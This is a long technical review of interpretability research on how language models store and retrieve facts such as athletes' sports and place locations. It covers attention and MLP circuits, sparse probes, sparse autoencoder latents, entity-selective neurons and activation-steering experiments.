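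Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages reduced the probe's accuracy only slightly. An average contains nothing about a particular athlete, so from that layer on, attention could not move any more information about "Michael" to "Jordan". This suggests that the model finishes combining the parts of the name before it looks up the sport. Removing attention layer 0 or layer 1, by contrast, had a "catastrophic" effect on the lookup.

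The table shows how accuracy falls as the team removes more of the model. In the second row, the team also removes the example about Tiger Woods and the rest of the prompt, leaving only the name.

| What the team kept | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt and all components | about 90% | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

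Without attention, the lookup is a stack of MLP layers that works on a single vector. Most of the information this stack needs is already at the final name token when layer 2 begins.

The last row helps explain how the model gets from the name to the sport. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer receive the same input, so at "Jordan", MLP layer 0 receives only the embedding of "Jordan". Its output is the same for every Jordan, and a second table of embeddings could replace it. Since MLP layer 1 can also be removed, with a loss of four percentage points, the first step consists almost entirely of attention heads moving embeddings to the end of the name.

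The Google DeepMind team found that MLP layer 1 seems to help later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and therefore whether to fetch a sport, but that it has little to do with which sport they fetch.

For names of exactly two tokens, the team could simplify the first step further by fixing how strongly the heads in layers 0 and 1 attend to each position. The vector that enters layer 2 is then a plain sum:

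x = F(first name) + L(last name) + constant.

F and L are tables with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. L("Duncan") is the embedding of "Duncan" plus the output of MLP layer 0 for that token. F("Tim") is what the attention heads write at the surname when they copy information from "Tim". The vectors in the two tables point in different directions, so later layers can distinguish "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname.

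A linear probe on such a sum has the same limits as one on averaged word vectors, so the MLP layers have to combine the two names first. The reduced model, which applies MLP layers 2 to 6 to this sum, gives the right sport for 86% of the athletes with two-token names. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 81% in the table, which also covers longer names.

### Layers that introduce the sport and layers that amplify it

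The patching results seem to conflict with the claim that the lookup is mostly complete by layer 6. When the Google DeepMind team traced what head 20 of layer 16 reads, MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 had particularly large effects. But a probe can identify most athletes' sports before any of these layers has run.

The conflict disappears if, as the team suspects, these layers amplify a sport that earlier layers have introduced. Suppose that after layer 6, a basketball player's scores are 1.0 for basketball, 0.6 for baseball and 0.2 for football. The probe predicts basketball, with a softmax probability of 47%. If later layers triple all three scores, the probability rises to 72%, but the prediction stays the same, and so does the accuracy. Path patching detects the change because it measures how far apart the scores are.

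For this reason the team judged its simplified circuit by accuracy. A layer introduces the sport if the probe gets more athletes right after it than before. If patching a layer has a large effect but the probe's accuracy rises little, the layer is probably amplifying a signal that is already there. Neither measurement alone would separate the two roles. A study that measured only effects on the output could easily mistake layer 11 for the place where the model looks up the sport.

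The separation is not perfect, however. With attention removed, accuracy still rises from 85% after layer 6 to 94% after layer 15, which only the MLP layers can have caused. Amplification alone cannot explain this rise, because tripling every score does not change which one is highest. For roughly one athlete in eleven, the later layers must either contribute to the lookup or remove something that was causing the probe's errors. The team did not test each of these layers separately.

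### The same sequence for other kinds of fact

Naming an athlete's sport is a narrow task, chosen because three sports cover many athletes. Geva and colleagues had already described a similar sequence for a wide range of facts, such as which company owns Beats Music. They used about 1,200 questions for each of two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly.

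Their main tool was attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another over several neighbouring layers. When they stopped the last position from attending to the entity's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which say what the question is about, lowered it by 35% to 45%. Blocking these words had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the name did. The model therefore seems to bring the topic of the question to the last position before the attribute.

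To study the lookup, they measured what share of the 50 top-scoring tokens at the end of the name were uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. In both models, this share approached 50% in the later layers. The averaged embeddings of the name's tokens gave only 4.1% in GPT-2, so the embeddings alone can't explain the later share. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the final name token cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers in the same way cut it by less than 30%. This agrees with the result from Pythia that early MLP layers do most of the lookup.

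For the last step, they checked whether the model's answer was the top-scoring token in any single attention layer's output at the last position. In GPT-2, this was true for 68.2% of the questions, while the same test on MLP layers gave 31.3%. In the cases where an attention layer's top token was the answer, the answer ranked only about thousandth on average among the tokens favoured by the vector at the name, so the attention heads do more than copy the most prominent thing about an entity.

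These figures are approximate for two reasons. Converting a vector from the middle of a model into vocabulary scores gives only a rough picture of what the vector contains, especially in early layers. Attention knockout can also miss information that moved before the blocked layers, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found components in the same two places in more recent models: early MLP and attention layers at the name, and middle to late layers at the last position. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B use a similar pathway when given a picture instead of a name. The three LLaVA models it tested don't use a similar pathway for pictures. Their underlying language models look up facts about a written name in early MLP layers, but the LLaVA models don't use those layers in the same way for a picture.

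### Heads that extract the sport when nobody asks for it

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that many of the heads that carry attributes to the answer also carry ones the question doesn't ask for. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head in Pythia 2.8B still raises the score for "basketball" as the next word.

They split each head's direct contribution to the answer by the tokens it came from. They called a head a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution came from the name as from the question words. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and mixed heads lie in between. The subject heads for sport include head 20 of layer 16 and head 9 of layer 21. The weights of head 9 produce "tennis" from the vector for Roger Federer, nothing clear from the vector for Stephen Hawking, and "fight" from the vector for the Colosseum.

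For "plays the sport of", relation heads raise the scores of many sports at once, almost regardless of the athlete, and the MLP layers at the last position do the same. Suppose the name adds 2 points each to "basketball", "NBA" and "Chicago", and the question adds 2 points each to "basketball", "tennis" and "football". Only "basketball" gets 4 points, so the model can give the right answer even though neither the name nor the question identifies it alone.

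Path patching with an athlete of another sport mostly misses this second source, because the source makes a similar contribution for both athletes. The Google DeepMind circuit explains why Pythia gives basketball a higher probability than baseball for Michael Jordan, but not why it names a sport at all. Chughtai and colleagues measured both parts by removing the direct contribution of each group of components and recording how far the probability of the right answer fell. The probabilities below are typical values (geometric means) calculated from their losses for sports.

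| Direct contribution removed | Increase in loss | Typical probability of the right sport |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Subject heads | 17% | 45% |
| Relation heads | 254% | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 346% | 5% |
| MLP layers | 483% | 2% |

The small figure for subject heads is surprising if head 20 of layer 16 is so important. This may be partly because mixed heads also take the sport from the name, and seven of the ten most influential heads for this question are mixed. Removing only direct contributions also leaves intact what head 20 writes at the name for later heads to use. The loss also depends on every token in the vocabulary, so components that raise all sports above words such as "his" affect it a lot. These numbers come from only 15 athletes, and the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge.

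Chughtai and colleagues' account differs from that of Geva and colleagues, who describe the last position as using the question to select an attribute from the name. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads whose attention to the name depended on the question in an interpretable way, all of them concerned with countries. The extraction figures from GPT-2 fit both accounts. Blocking the question words lowered the share of questions with an extraction from 68.2% to 31.5%. That would happen if the heads used the question to choose an attribute, or if the answer ranked first only when contributions from the name and the question were added together.

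The addition may be less simple in larger models. In Pythia 6.9B, a relation head that attends only to the question words can pick out basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the question words from attending to the name, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every athlete. Other heads had evidently copied facts about the athlete to the question words first.

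### Attention after layer 2 in newer models

The division in Pythia, where attention finishes before the MLP layers begin, may not hold in other models. Guo and colleagues found that in the Gemma and Llama models where they had trained sport probes, attention heads after layer 2 also affect how readable the sport is at the name.

The heads may still be combining the parts of the name, particularly if it has many tokens. They may also be amplifying the sport, as head 20 of layer 16 does at the name token in Pythia. In either case, the MLP layers could do the lookup. But the heads could also supply part of the fact, and Guo and colleagues don't rule this out. They didn't edit these heads because the heads might have other functions and because the earlier work had attributed most of the lookup to MLP layers. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing where to edit, but they aren't independent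 evidence that MLP layers alone do the lookup in these models.

The disagreement is also partly a matter of degree. Removing later attention from Pythia lowered accuracy somewhat, and Guo and colleagues don't report accuracy for the same removal in their models. The two results would be compatible if a probe on Llama 3 8B still got 85% of the athletes right without attention from layer 2 onwards, but if accuracy fell to 50%, the Pythia circuit would be a poor description of Llama.

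*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* concludes that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual associations in early attention layers, because blocking those layers harms recall so much. This doesn't follow, because removing one of Pythia's first two attention layers also ruins the lookup, although those layers mainly move the parts of the name to where the MLP layers can use them. Another test in the same paper is evidence against its conclusion. When the layers that a separate measure had singled out in Qwen 2.5 1.5B were severed, the drop was 8% for attention layers and 84% for MLP layers. The paper treats the blocking experiment as more reliable. Replacing early attention with its average after the name's tokens have been combined, as in Pythia, would distinguish moving a name from looking it up.

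### Trying to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

The Google DeepMind team narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers, then tried to work out how the neurons in those layers turn two name tokens into a sport. The team considers this attempt mostly a failure, though it ruled out two simple explanations.

The first was single-step detokenization, in which individual neurons recognise combinations of tokens directly. Let m be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let j be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes

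max(0, m + j − 1)

gives 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. One such neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the team supposed that each neuron recognises several names, and that many neurons together add every known fact about an athlete in one step.

If this were right, none of the five layers would depend on another's output. The team replaced the route between each pair of layers with its average and found significant losses, especially on routes that start at MLP layer 2. This is not quite decisive, because layer 2 might only apply a fixed change to each token, such as doubling the surname's embedding, and later layers might depend on that change.

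The team also tested the prediction that the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete, and found little support for it. They collected nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan, including his college state, his shirt number and his role in *Space Jam*, then removed each neuron in turn and measured the effect on each fact. For almost every pair of facts, a neuron's effect on one did not predict its effect on the other. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA draft, 1984, and the year he played at the Olympics, 1992, perhaps because both answers are years.

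A third test asked whether the neurons that feed head 20 of layer 16 combine the names themselves. For a neuron's average activation E, the team computed

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither).

A neuron that responds only to both names together gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. One that adds up separate responses to "Michael" and "Jordan" gives 0, and one that responds fully to either gives −1. The team then measured how much of the total arises in the neuron's own nonlinear function. The median share was about 23%, so most of the combining had already happened in earlier layers. The team made many subjective choices in this experiment and warns against relying on it too heavily, but all three tests count against the hypothesis.

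Under the second explanation, "hash and lookup", the layers do build on each other. The summed inputs for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith are similar because they share a first name, but that is almost no evidence about their sports. The first few layers might therefore scramble, or hash, the inputs so that names sharing a token are no longer similar. Later layers would then map each scrambled name to the athlete's sport. Scrambling requires no knowledge of athletes, and even a randomly initialised MLP layer should be decent at it.

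Two results count against a strict version of this, which predicts that no probe could read the sport while the early layers are scrambling and that accuracy would then jump. The team trained new probes after each layer on 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%, with ten different splits. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step from layer 4 to layer 5. Strict scrambling would also process famous and invented names the same way. The team combined all the single-token first names and surnames on its list and found that MLP outputs were larger for the combinations that belonged to known athletes, even in layer 1.

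The remaining evidence is more favourable. If a function f only adds up contributions from first names and surnames, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan).

Most MLP layers' outputs scored between 60% and 70% on a scale where 0% means that this equation holds and 100% means that the structure is gone. The residual stream rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. So the early layers partly scramble the names, but they also add information about the sport.

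The team tends to believe this mixed version, which is very hard to refute. For example, they took each athlete's vector, removed the part that lies in the space spanned by all the other athletes' vectors, and applied a layer 5 neuron that responds more to baseball players. The neuron still picked out baseball players with an AUC of about 0.6, apparently using information unique to each athlete. But if every baseball player's vector is a common baseball direction plus noise, the other vectors capture that direction imperfectly, and some of it survives the removal. The neuron could then be amplifying this remaining "plays baseball" signal rather than looking up individual athletes.

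The team came to think there may be little more to find. A network that applies a general rule has to compute intermediate results, which researchers can hope to recognise. Memorised facts offer no such results, because knowing one athlete's sport does not help to work out another's. Training also does not favour an arrangement that is easy to understand, such as one neuron per athlete, over a tangled one that fits more facts into the same weights. The team therefore recommends treating the early layers as a large table that turns names into vectors, and studying what those vectors contain and how later layers use them.

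This argument explains the failure, but it doesn't prove that nobody could do better. The team had only 1,500 athletes to test ideas about five layers of roughly 10,000 neurons each, so many accounts could fit the data. Names also have some structure that a network can use, such as a surname that suggests where an athlete comes from. And a model may learn some facts by building on others. If it derives an athlete's sport from a team it already connects with him, for instance, there would be an intermediate result to find.

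## Whether single neurons or sparse features carry the fact

An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B assigns a weight to each of about 3,500 entries in the activation. It could be equally accurate whether the model stored "plays basketball" in one unit or spread it over thousands. To find out which, researchers limit how many units a probe may use, or look for single units that respond to one fact, place or person.

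### Probes that may use only a few neurons

A sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes on MLP neurons in seven Pythia models and varied k. With k = 1, the probe applies a threshold to a single neuron. Neurons suit this test better than single entries of the residual stream because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, while single residual stream entries have no special role.

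"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested over 100 features, including people's occupations. In early layers, the models tended to represent a feature with several neurons that each also responded to other things. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as whether a text is in French. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average.

To find location-sensitive neurons in Llama 2, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the weights of their trained coordinate probes. When they used the weights of the closest matches as probes, the scores varied strongly with a place's true location. Nobody trained these neurons on coordinates, so they are better evidence than a trained probe that the model itself has learned something about location. However, Llama 2 7B has more than 350,000 neurons, and a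 search that large will turn up some matches by chance. A neuron that tracks longitude across the world also may not distinguish Brooklyn from the Bronx.

### Probes on the latents of a sparse autoencoder

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units for this question. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to replace them with better ones. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of latents z, then rebuilds the activation from them:

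z = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

JumpReLU keeps a number that exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents. The second term forces the autoencoder to describe each activation with few latents, in the hope that each will stand for one concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and chose ones with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. To build a basketball probe, they first encode the activation for every training name. For each latent i, they then compute how much its average differs between the basketball players, T₁, and the other athletes, T₀:

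Dᵢ = | (1/|T₁|) Σ_{j∈T₁} zⱼᵢ − (1/|T₀|) Σ_{j∈T₀} zⱼᵢ |.

They keep the k latents with the largest Dᵢ, where k is usually 16 or 128, and fit a logistic regression on those alone. The regression penalizes the absolute values of the weights, which tends to set some of them to exactly zero.

The selection step can rank latents badly because it compares only their averages. A latent that averages 12 on basketball players and 1 on others has a difference of 11. A latent that activates at 300 for one player in twenty and at zero for everyone else has a difference of 15, so it ranks higher even though it misses 95% of the players. Keeping 128 latents instead of one reduces the harm from such mistakes.

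The main comparison was between a researcher who can choose among the five ordinary probing methods and one who can also choose an SAE probe. Both pick the method with the best validation score for each task. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and had a slightly lower average test score than the first. An extra option can lower the test score if it gets the best validation score by luck.

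SAE probes did not help on average with poorer training data either. Results in Llama 3.1 8B were similar, except on a few tasks where SAE probes helped. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post on the project.

Kantamneni and colleagues report scores on basketball and Manhattan for six versions of the SAE probe, which differ in which autoencoder they use and how they combine the tokens of the name.

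| Task | Ordinary probe, last token | Six SAE probes | Ordinary probe, all tokens weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays basketball | 0.995 | 0.960 to 0.990 | 0.996 |
| In Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.716 to 0.805 | 0.872 |

Two of the SAE probes did slightly better than the ordinary last-token probe on Manhattan, but none came close to the ordinary probe that reads every token. If Gemma had a clear latent for Manhattan, an SAE probe should have found it easily. The autoencoder may also lose part of a weak signal, because its reconstruction is never exact and a probe on its latents can't use what it leaves out. An obscure school's borough has little effect on most text, so training does little to make the autoencoder preserve it.

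Better autoencoders may close some of the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller Gemma 2 2B, and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *ProbeSAE* (Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, 2026) targets the gap directly by fine-tuning an existing autoencoder with an added term that rewards latents from which a sparse probe can predict a given label. But a high score from a latent shaped by labels is weaker evidence that the model itself represents the concept as a unit.

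### The best single latents

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested latents one at a time. For each dataset, they took the 128 with the largest difference in averages, found the best one, and had GPT-4o describe it from the texts in which it is active. They list a selection of the results, including these four:

| Task | AUC of the best latent | Automatic description, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| In Italy | 0.989 | Researchers and scientific authors |
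| In the United Kingdom | 0.978 | Professional roles, locations and organisations |
| Plays basketball | 0.943 | Basketball teams, players and terms |
| Is an actor | 0.830 | Well-known actors and film figures |

The basketball latent is strong evidence that Gemma 2 9B represents the sport, or at least the topic of basketball, in a fairly concentrated form, but it does clearly worse than the ordinary probe. One possible reason is feature absorption, which Kantamneni and colleagues mention as a known problem with SAEs. A general latent can stay inactive on an example because a more specific one activates instead. A latent for a famous player or his team might absorb "basketball", and a probe that reads only the general latent would then miss him.

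Probes for other occupations also need more than one latent. The ordinary last-token probe scored 0.981 for politicians, 0.961 for journalists and 0.959 for singers, and the best SAE probes scored 0.959, 0.939 and 0.946. In a separate test on historical figures, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that their probe for politicians needed all eight of its latents.

The selection includes no latent for football, baseball or any of the boroughs. For Manhattan, a single latent is unlikely to score above 0.805, because scores on almost all datasets rose as the probe used more latents.

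The automatic description of the Italian latent is clearly misleading, and Kantamneni and colleagues think the latent responds to Italian concepts. It may instead respond to Italian-looking names, which occur in lists of scientific authors as well as on maps. It would then be detecting the language of a name, which helps identify places in Italy but not places in the Bronx. A high score on one dataset does not show what a unit responds to in general. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found that neurons in BERT had seemed interpretable only because of the dataset.

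A latent can also detect something narrower than its score suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one that identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

### Sparse features for place names

Starting from a label such as "in Italy" limits a search to the regions an experimenter thinks of. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, instead ask whether a unit has similar values for places that are close together. They measure this with Moran's I:

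I = (n / Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Here xᵢ is the unit's value for place i, x̄ is the average over all n places, and wᵢⱼ is larger for pairs of places that count as neighbours. I is positive if neighbours' values tend to lie on the same side of the average, and close to zero if the values are scattered without regard to location. A unit that is active only around one city can score well, even though it would be useless for predicting latitude across a country.

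They used Mistral 7B, an open model, and 20,343 names of populated places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states around New York City. They applied the measure to the model's activations at three layers and to sparse features from an autoencoder, and found features whose values vary with the places' locations.

The prompts make this result harder to interpret. Each prompt gives the region after the place name, to distinguish Liverpool in England from Liverpool in New York State, for example, and the activations are averaged over all the tokens. A feature that merely responds to the words "New York" would therefore have similar values across the whole state. De Sabbata and colleagues expected some of this similarity. Patterns finer than the regions in the prompts are better evidence that a feature encodes location, but they can also come from spelling. A feature that responds to Welsh-language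 names would cluster strongly within Wales without carrying any information about where a particular village is.

It is also uncertain whether SAE latents are better units than neurons for geographic facts. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), who found that SAE latents in GPT-2 small were worse than neurons at separating these facts from one another.

### Latents for known and unknown names

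Some latents indicate whether the model has any facts about a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, cities, films and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that lucky guesses can still put an entity in the wrong group.

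For every latent, they computed how often it was active at the final name token in each group. A latent's score for known entities is

s = f_known − f_unknown,

so a latent that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. They reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown entities. They then chose the latents whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, which rules out a latent that works only for basketball players. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

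The chosen latents respond to small changes in a name. The one for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan", and the one for unknown entities is active on "Michael Joordan". Neither indicates a sport or a city, because both work for all four entity types.

These latents also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues added the direction of the unknown-entity latent to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B then refused almost all questions about unknown entities and, in one example, a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activation itself, so these results show what the directions can do when exaggerated. The effects were smaller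 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The mechanism seems to involve the attention heads that fetch attributes from the name. Two such heads in Gemma 2 2B attend more to the names of known entities, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduces that attention. This is another way a sport that a probe can read could fail to reach the model's answer. An experimenter could also use the latents to score a sport probe separately on known and unknown athletes.

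### Neurons selective for one entity

In the most localised account of factual recall, each athlete or place has its own neuron. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) call such neurons entity cells in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, after a long-debated idea in neuroscience that a brain might have a single cell for one's grandmother. They searched for entity cells in seven open models, using 200 popular entities, and focused on Qwen2.5 7B.

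They gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each value z by the neuron's average and spread on 399 unrelated prompts. The neuron's score is then

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score favours neurons that respond strongly to the name whatever attribute comes before it. The top neuron becomes the candidate cell.

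The search covered all 28 of the model's layers, and for 99% of the entities the candidate was in layers 0 to 5. But the ranking can be unstable, because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with values of 4.0 and 4.1 scores 328, while one with values of 12 and 14 scores 169. The first ranks higher because its two values happen to be close together, even though it responds far less strongly.

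Yona and colleagues tested each candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. When the factor for the Obama cell was −3, a normalised measure of recall for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, the intervention substantially reduced recall for the cell's own entity without disrupting the model in 131 of the 200 cells.

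They interpret this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall, but multiplying a cell by −3 does more than remove it. Suppose the vector for a name has 10 units in the direction that identifies Obama, and the cell supplies 3 of them. Setting the cell to zero leaves 7 units, which may be enough for recall. Multiplying it by −3 replaces the 3 units with −9 and leaves −2. Recall could then fail even though other neurons normally supply most of the signal.

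They also tested whether a single cell is sufficient for a correct answer. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector for all entities, and set one entity's cell to its value for the real name or an exaggerated version of that value. They used 109 questions that the model had answered correctly with the name present, counting an answer as correct if the first token of a right answer was among the model's top five predictions. Setting the matching cell restored a correct answer in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% both for another entity's cell and for the average vector alone. They chose the degree of exaggeration, from 1 to 200 times, separately for each entity, and acknowledge that this may make the results look too good.

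The table shows how many of the 200 entities passed each test in five models. The second test allows up to five neurons per entity, but in Qwen2.5 7B one neuron was enough for 74 of the 75 entities that passed.

| Model | Passed the first test | Passed both | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131 | 75 | 38% |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 | 12% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 3% |
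| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 | 3% |

The chat version of Qwen2.5 7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. In the newer Qwen3 8B, the candidate neurons were again in early layers, but the causal evidence was weaker. Entity cells are therefore well supported for many famous entities in one model, but for very few in Llama and Mistral.

Yona and colleagues argue that these neurons respond to an entity's identity rather than to a string of letters. The top-ranked neuron stayed the same across most misspellings of Barack Obama, and across several scripts for Paris. But in their full list, Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, so these neurons may respond largely to the last word. Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, however, so the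 last word can't fully explain which neuron responds.

The list includes few entities like those in the sport and borough datasets. Its only athletes are Muhammad Ali, whose cell failed the first test, and the wrestler Chris Jericho, whose cell passed. New York City's cell passed, but the list contains none of the boroughs.

### Entity cells and the distributed lookup

The Google DeepMind team's results for Pythia 2.8B seem to contradict the idea of entity cells. Removing a cell for Michael Jordan should damage the model's recall of every fact about him, but in Pythia a neuron's effect on one of these facts hardly ever predicted its effect on another.

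Both results can be right because they concern different models and different kinds of entity. Most of Yona and colleagues' entities are countries, cities, famous people and films, which occur in training texts far more often than most of the 1,500 athletes. Qwen2.5 7B has about 114,000 neurons in its first six layers, too few for each person and place in its training texts to have its own, since these probably number in the millions. A model might use single neurons for the most common names and combinations of neurons for the rest, in which case a study of famous names would find single neurons and a study of ordinary athletes would not.

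The two accounts could also describe different steps within one model. Yona and colleagues suggest that a cell identifies the entity and so gives the model access to facts stored across many other components. A basketball probe cannot be reading the cell for Jimmy Butler, since that cell should be inactive for every other player. Either the cell or the layers after it must produce a signal common to all basketball players.

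This division of labour doesn't remove the conflict over Jordan in Pythia. If recall of all the facts about him depended on one neuron, they should still have failed together, wherever the model stored them. Jordan is famous, so Pythia may lack such neurons, as Llama and Mistral mostly seem to. One could test the two accounts on the same names by applying Yona and colleagues' ranking to famous and ordinary athletes in Pythia, then setting each top neuron to its average instead of reversing it.

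## What interventions and edits show about where the fact is stored

A probe's score does not show whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads, or which weights encode the sport. Researchers change a model's activations to test whether it uses a direction, and change its weights to find where it stores a fact. Either change can alter the model's answer without touching the weights that originally held the fact, so the many successful edits are weaker evidence about where the fact is stored than they seem.

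### Changing an athlete's sport in the activations

A probe for three sports has three weight vectors, and its prediction depends only on the part of the activation that lies in the subspace they span. An experimenter can therefore swap that part between two athletes and leave the rest alone:

x′ = x_Duncan + P(x_Brett − x_Duncan).

Here x_Duncan and x_Brett are the vectors at the ends of the names Tim Duncan and George Brett, and P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the probe's subspace. The new vector keeps the part of x_Duncan outside the subspace, but the probe now predicts baseball. If the model predicts baseball too, its later layers must get the sport from directions that overlap with the probe's.

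A large edit along a probe's direction can affect a head even if that direction overlaps only slightly with the one the head reads. Suppose a head reads along a direction r, and the experimenter moves the activation a distance c along the probe's direction w, where r and w have length 1. The head's input changes by c(r · w). If r · w is 0.1, moving ten times the usual distance along w affects the head as much as moving the usual distance along r. Swapping values between two real athletes keeps the change to a normal size, so a successful swap would be good evidence that the model uses the subspace. The Google DeepMind team's weights-derived probe needs this test less, because its weights already come from a head that carries the sport to the answer.

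Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, describe a similar experiment by Hernandez and colleagues on musicians and their instruments. Hernandez and colleagues approximated everything the model does between the activation s at a musician's name and the vector o just before the output by one linear map, o ≈ Ws + b. They obtained W by averaging the model's derivatives over a few examples. To make the model treat Miles Davis, a trumpeter, as a guitarist, they added

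Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the activation at his name, where o is the output vector for the trumpet and o′ the one for the guitar. This worked slightly better than substituting the whole activation of a real guitarist. The model therefore seems to read the instrument along the directions in W.

None of this locates the weights that store the fact, because the experimenter intervenes after the model has retrieved it. An experiment on chemical elements shows this limit clearly. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 70B the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", which names no element. At layer 20, they replaced the activation at the last word with one they had calculated for a particular element from the activations of the others, assuming that the elements lie along a spiral. With the best spirals,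 over 70% of the model's answers were within 2 of the right atomic number. When they shuffled the atomic numbers first, the method performed poorly. The later layers can use such a vector, but the experimenters supplied the number, so the result cannot show which weights normally supply it.

### Moving a city or a release year

The closest experiments on places concern countries rather than boroughs. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict coordinates from city names in the open 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo. They then gave the model a city followed by "is located in the country of" and changed the layer 12 activation at the end of the city's name. They made this change in 80 small steps, which brought the probe's prediction closer to the true location in one version and made it worse in the other.

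The steps towards the true location raised the share of correct answers by only 0.18 percentage points, while the steps away from it lowered the share by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates could not help much. They take the drop as evidence that the model relies on its representation of space.

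The collapse is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If the steps follow a squared error, they have no natural stopping point, because a larger error makes the next step larger. After 80 steps, the activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and the model could fail at almost any question about the city. Random changes of the same length would be a useful comparison. Chen and colleagues describe random changes only for a different test, in which a separate classifier predicted the country from the model's last layer. Random noise did not change that classifier's accuracy.

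In the classifier test, they also moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country. Because the scores moved in the expected directions, the effect was more specific than a collapse. But an edit that changes the longitude predicted by the probe may also weaken a feature for Asia or Japan, so the model does not necessarily use longitude itself.

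Modell steered Llama 2 7B's representation of the years in which songs, films and books came out, but not the map of US places that he found in the same model. For each of 1,400 works, he added 100 φ̂(z) to the activation at the end of the title, where φ̂(z) is the estimated contribution of the target year z. He then measured the probability that the model would name a year within two years of the target.

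Steering worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. Its effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. The model remained about as likely to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s, so the changes did not simply break it. But the changes were very large. Under the method's formula, an α of 1 would already add the target year's whole contribution. The experiment shows that later layers respond to this direction, but a change of normal size might have had little effect.

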